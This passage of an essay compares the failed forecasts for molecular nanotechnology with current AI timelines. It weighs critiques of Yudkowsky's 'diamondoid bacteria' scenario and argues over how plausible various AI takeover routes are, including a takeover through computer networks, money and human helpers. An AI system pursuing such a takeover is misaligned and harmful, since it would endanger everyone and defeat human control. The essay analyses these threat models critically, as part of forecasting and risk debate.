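| Who loses if control fails | Everyone, if replicators escape, though engineers could probably avoid building that kind | Possibly everyone, including the winner, with no known way to rule it out |

Commercial return probably explains most of the difference. Investors would have had to pay for an assembler in full before it was worth anything, whereas each improvement in AI can help fund the next. Doubts about superintelligence are therefore unlikely to stop the AI race the way doubts about assemblers stopped research on molecular manufacturing, because a company can think superintelligence is a fantasy and still want a better model than its competitor's.

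The stakes in the last row do not make a poor forecast more accurate. Yudkowsky thought nanowar could kill everyone too, and his dates were still inaccurate.

### Dates drawn from intuition and trends

The failure of the nanotechnology forecasts should make people suspicious of AI dates that come from averaging experts' impressions, as Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology did. Such dates still vary widely. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts, assuming that general AI arrives this century. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but we have no measurement we can use to decide which group to believe.

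Forecasters who extrapolate from data have a stronger basis for their predictions, but Drexler did this too. His 1993 prediction started from the shrinking of electronic devices. Chips kept shrinking for decades because chipmakers improved how they print and etch patterns on silicon. They never had to learn how to build with individual molecules, so the trend was a poor guide to when assemblers would arrive, even though it was a fair guide to the size of transistors.

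METR's measurements roughly track the length of software tasks that AI can complete, so they support a forecast that AI will soon complete longer ones. Forecasting that one company will gain a decisive advantage over the world also requires assumptions about factories, armies and the pace of experiments, and nobody has a trend line for those.

### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Some AI scenarios still depend on nanotechnology, such as the "diamondoid" (diamond-like) bacteria in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. titotal reviewed the research to find out how plausible that scenario was.

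One basic step in building such machines is for a tool to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bond the pair there and pull away. At this scale, a tool can't just grip and release. titotal compared the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand off. In one simulation by the Nanofactory Collaboration's researchers, the tool pulled the carbon back off the surface in four attempts out of five. A later paper claimed that the step worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tools would also fuse and become useless if they touched.

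titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was very far off, and said nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

The CBN experiments have since made part of this argument outdated. titotal wrote in 2023 that placing "one measly dimer" (a pair of atoms) had proved too hard, and three years later researchers were doing it routinely, although on silicon rather than diamond. titotal had allowed that the field might revive, and a four-atom chain is still very far from a flying machine.

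On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter largely accepted the post's criticism of human research but argued that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology in a few years. The commenter guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing", but only about 5 percent that it would consist of diamondoid. A LessWrong reader similarly objected that most of the post was about what people could achieve in the near term.

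titotal replied that experiments would set the pace. An AI that relied on human laboratories would have to work at roughly human speed, and one that wanted an automated laboratory would first need people to build it, which would probably take more than a few years. The commenter thought that superintelligences with an obedient country at their disposal could build one in a year or two. titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would exist or cooperate, and that nobody in such a country would warn the rest of the world.

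The commenter is right that we can't infer what a superintelligence could do from slow human progress. But the scenario then depends on a second technology that nobody has built, which makes it less likely even by the commenter's own numbers. If there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligences could build nanofactories in time, a takeover that requires nanofactories is at most half as likely as the arrival of superintelligences. This reduction doesn't apply to scenarios in which the AI uses computer networks, money and human helpers, although those scenarios give people more time to stop it.

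### Advice with a deadline

The missing race most undermines advice that made sense only if the deadline was real. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could not risk being "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". If he had finished a superhuman AI on schedule in 2008, without understanding how to make it safe, he would have risked everybody's life to prevent a war that was not going to happen.

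Bill Joy's opposite advice would have been a much cheaper mistake. If governments had given up molecular manufacturing in 2000, the world would have lost some interesting surface chemistry and the chance of greater benefits later, but it could have changed its mind at any time. (Giving up genetic engineering and robotics, as Joy also suggested, would have cost far more.)

Some people want to rush AI because they think China is about to win, and others want air strikes on rogue data centres because they think superintelligence is about to kill everyone. Both groups rely on a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. Either forecast could be as wrong as Yudkowsky's was in 2000, and neither a hurried superintelligence nor a war between nuclear powers can be undone. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between powerful models is easier to justify on uncertain evidence. If the danger is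 decades away, companies will have lost a few months on each model, and Congress can repeal the rule.
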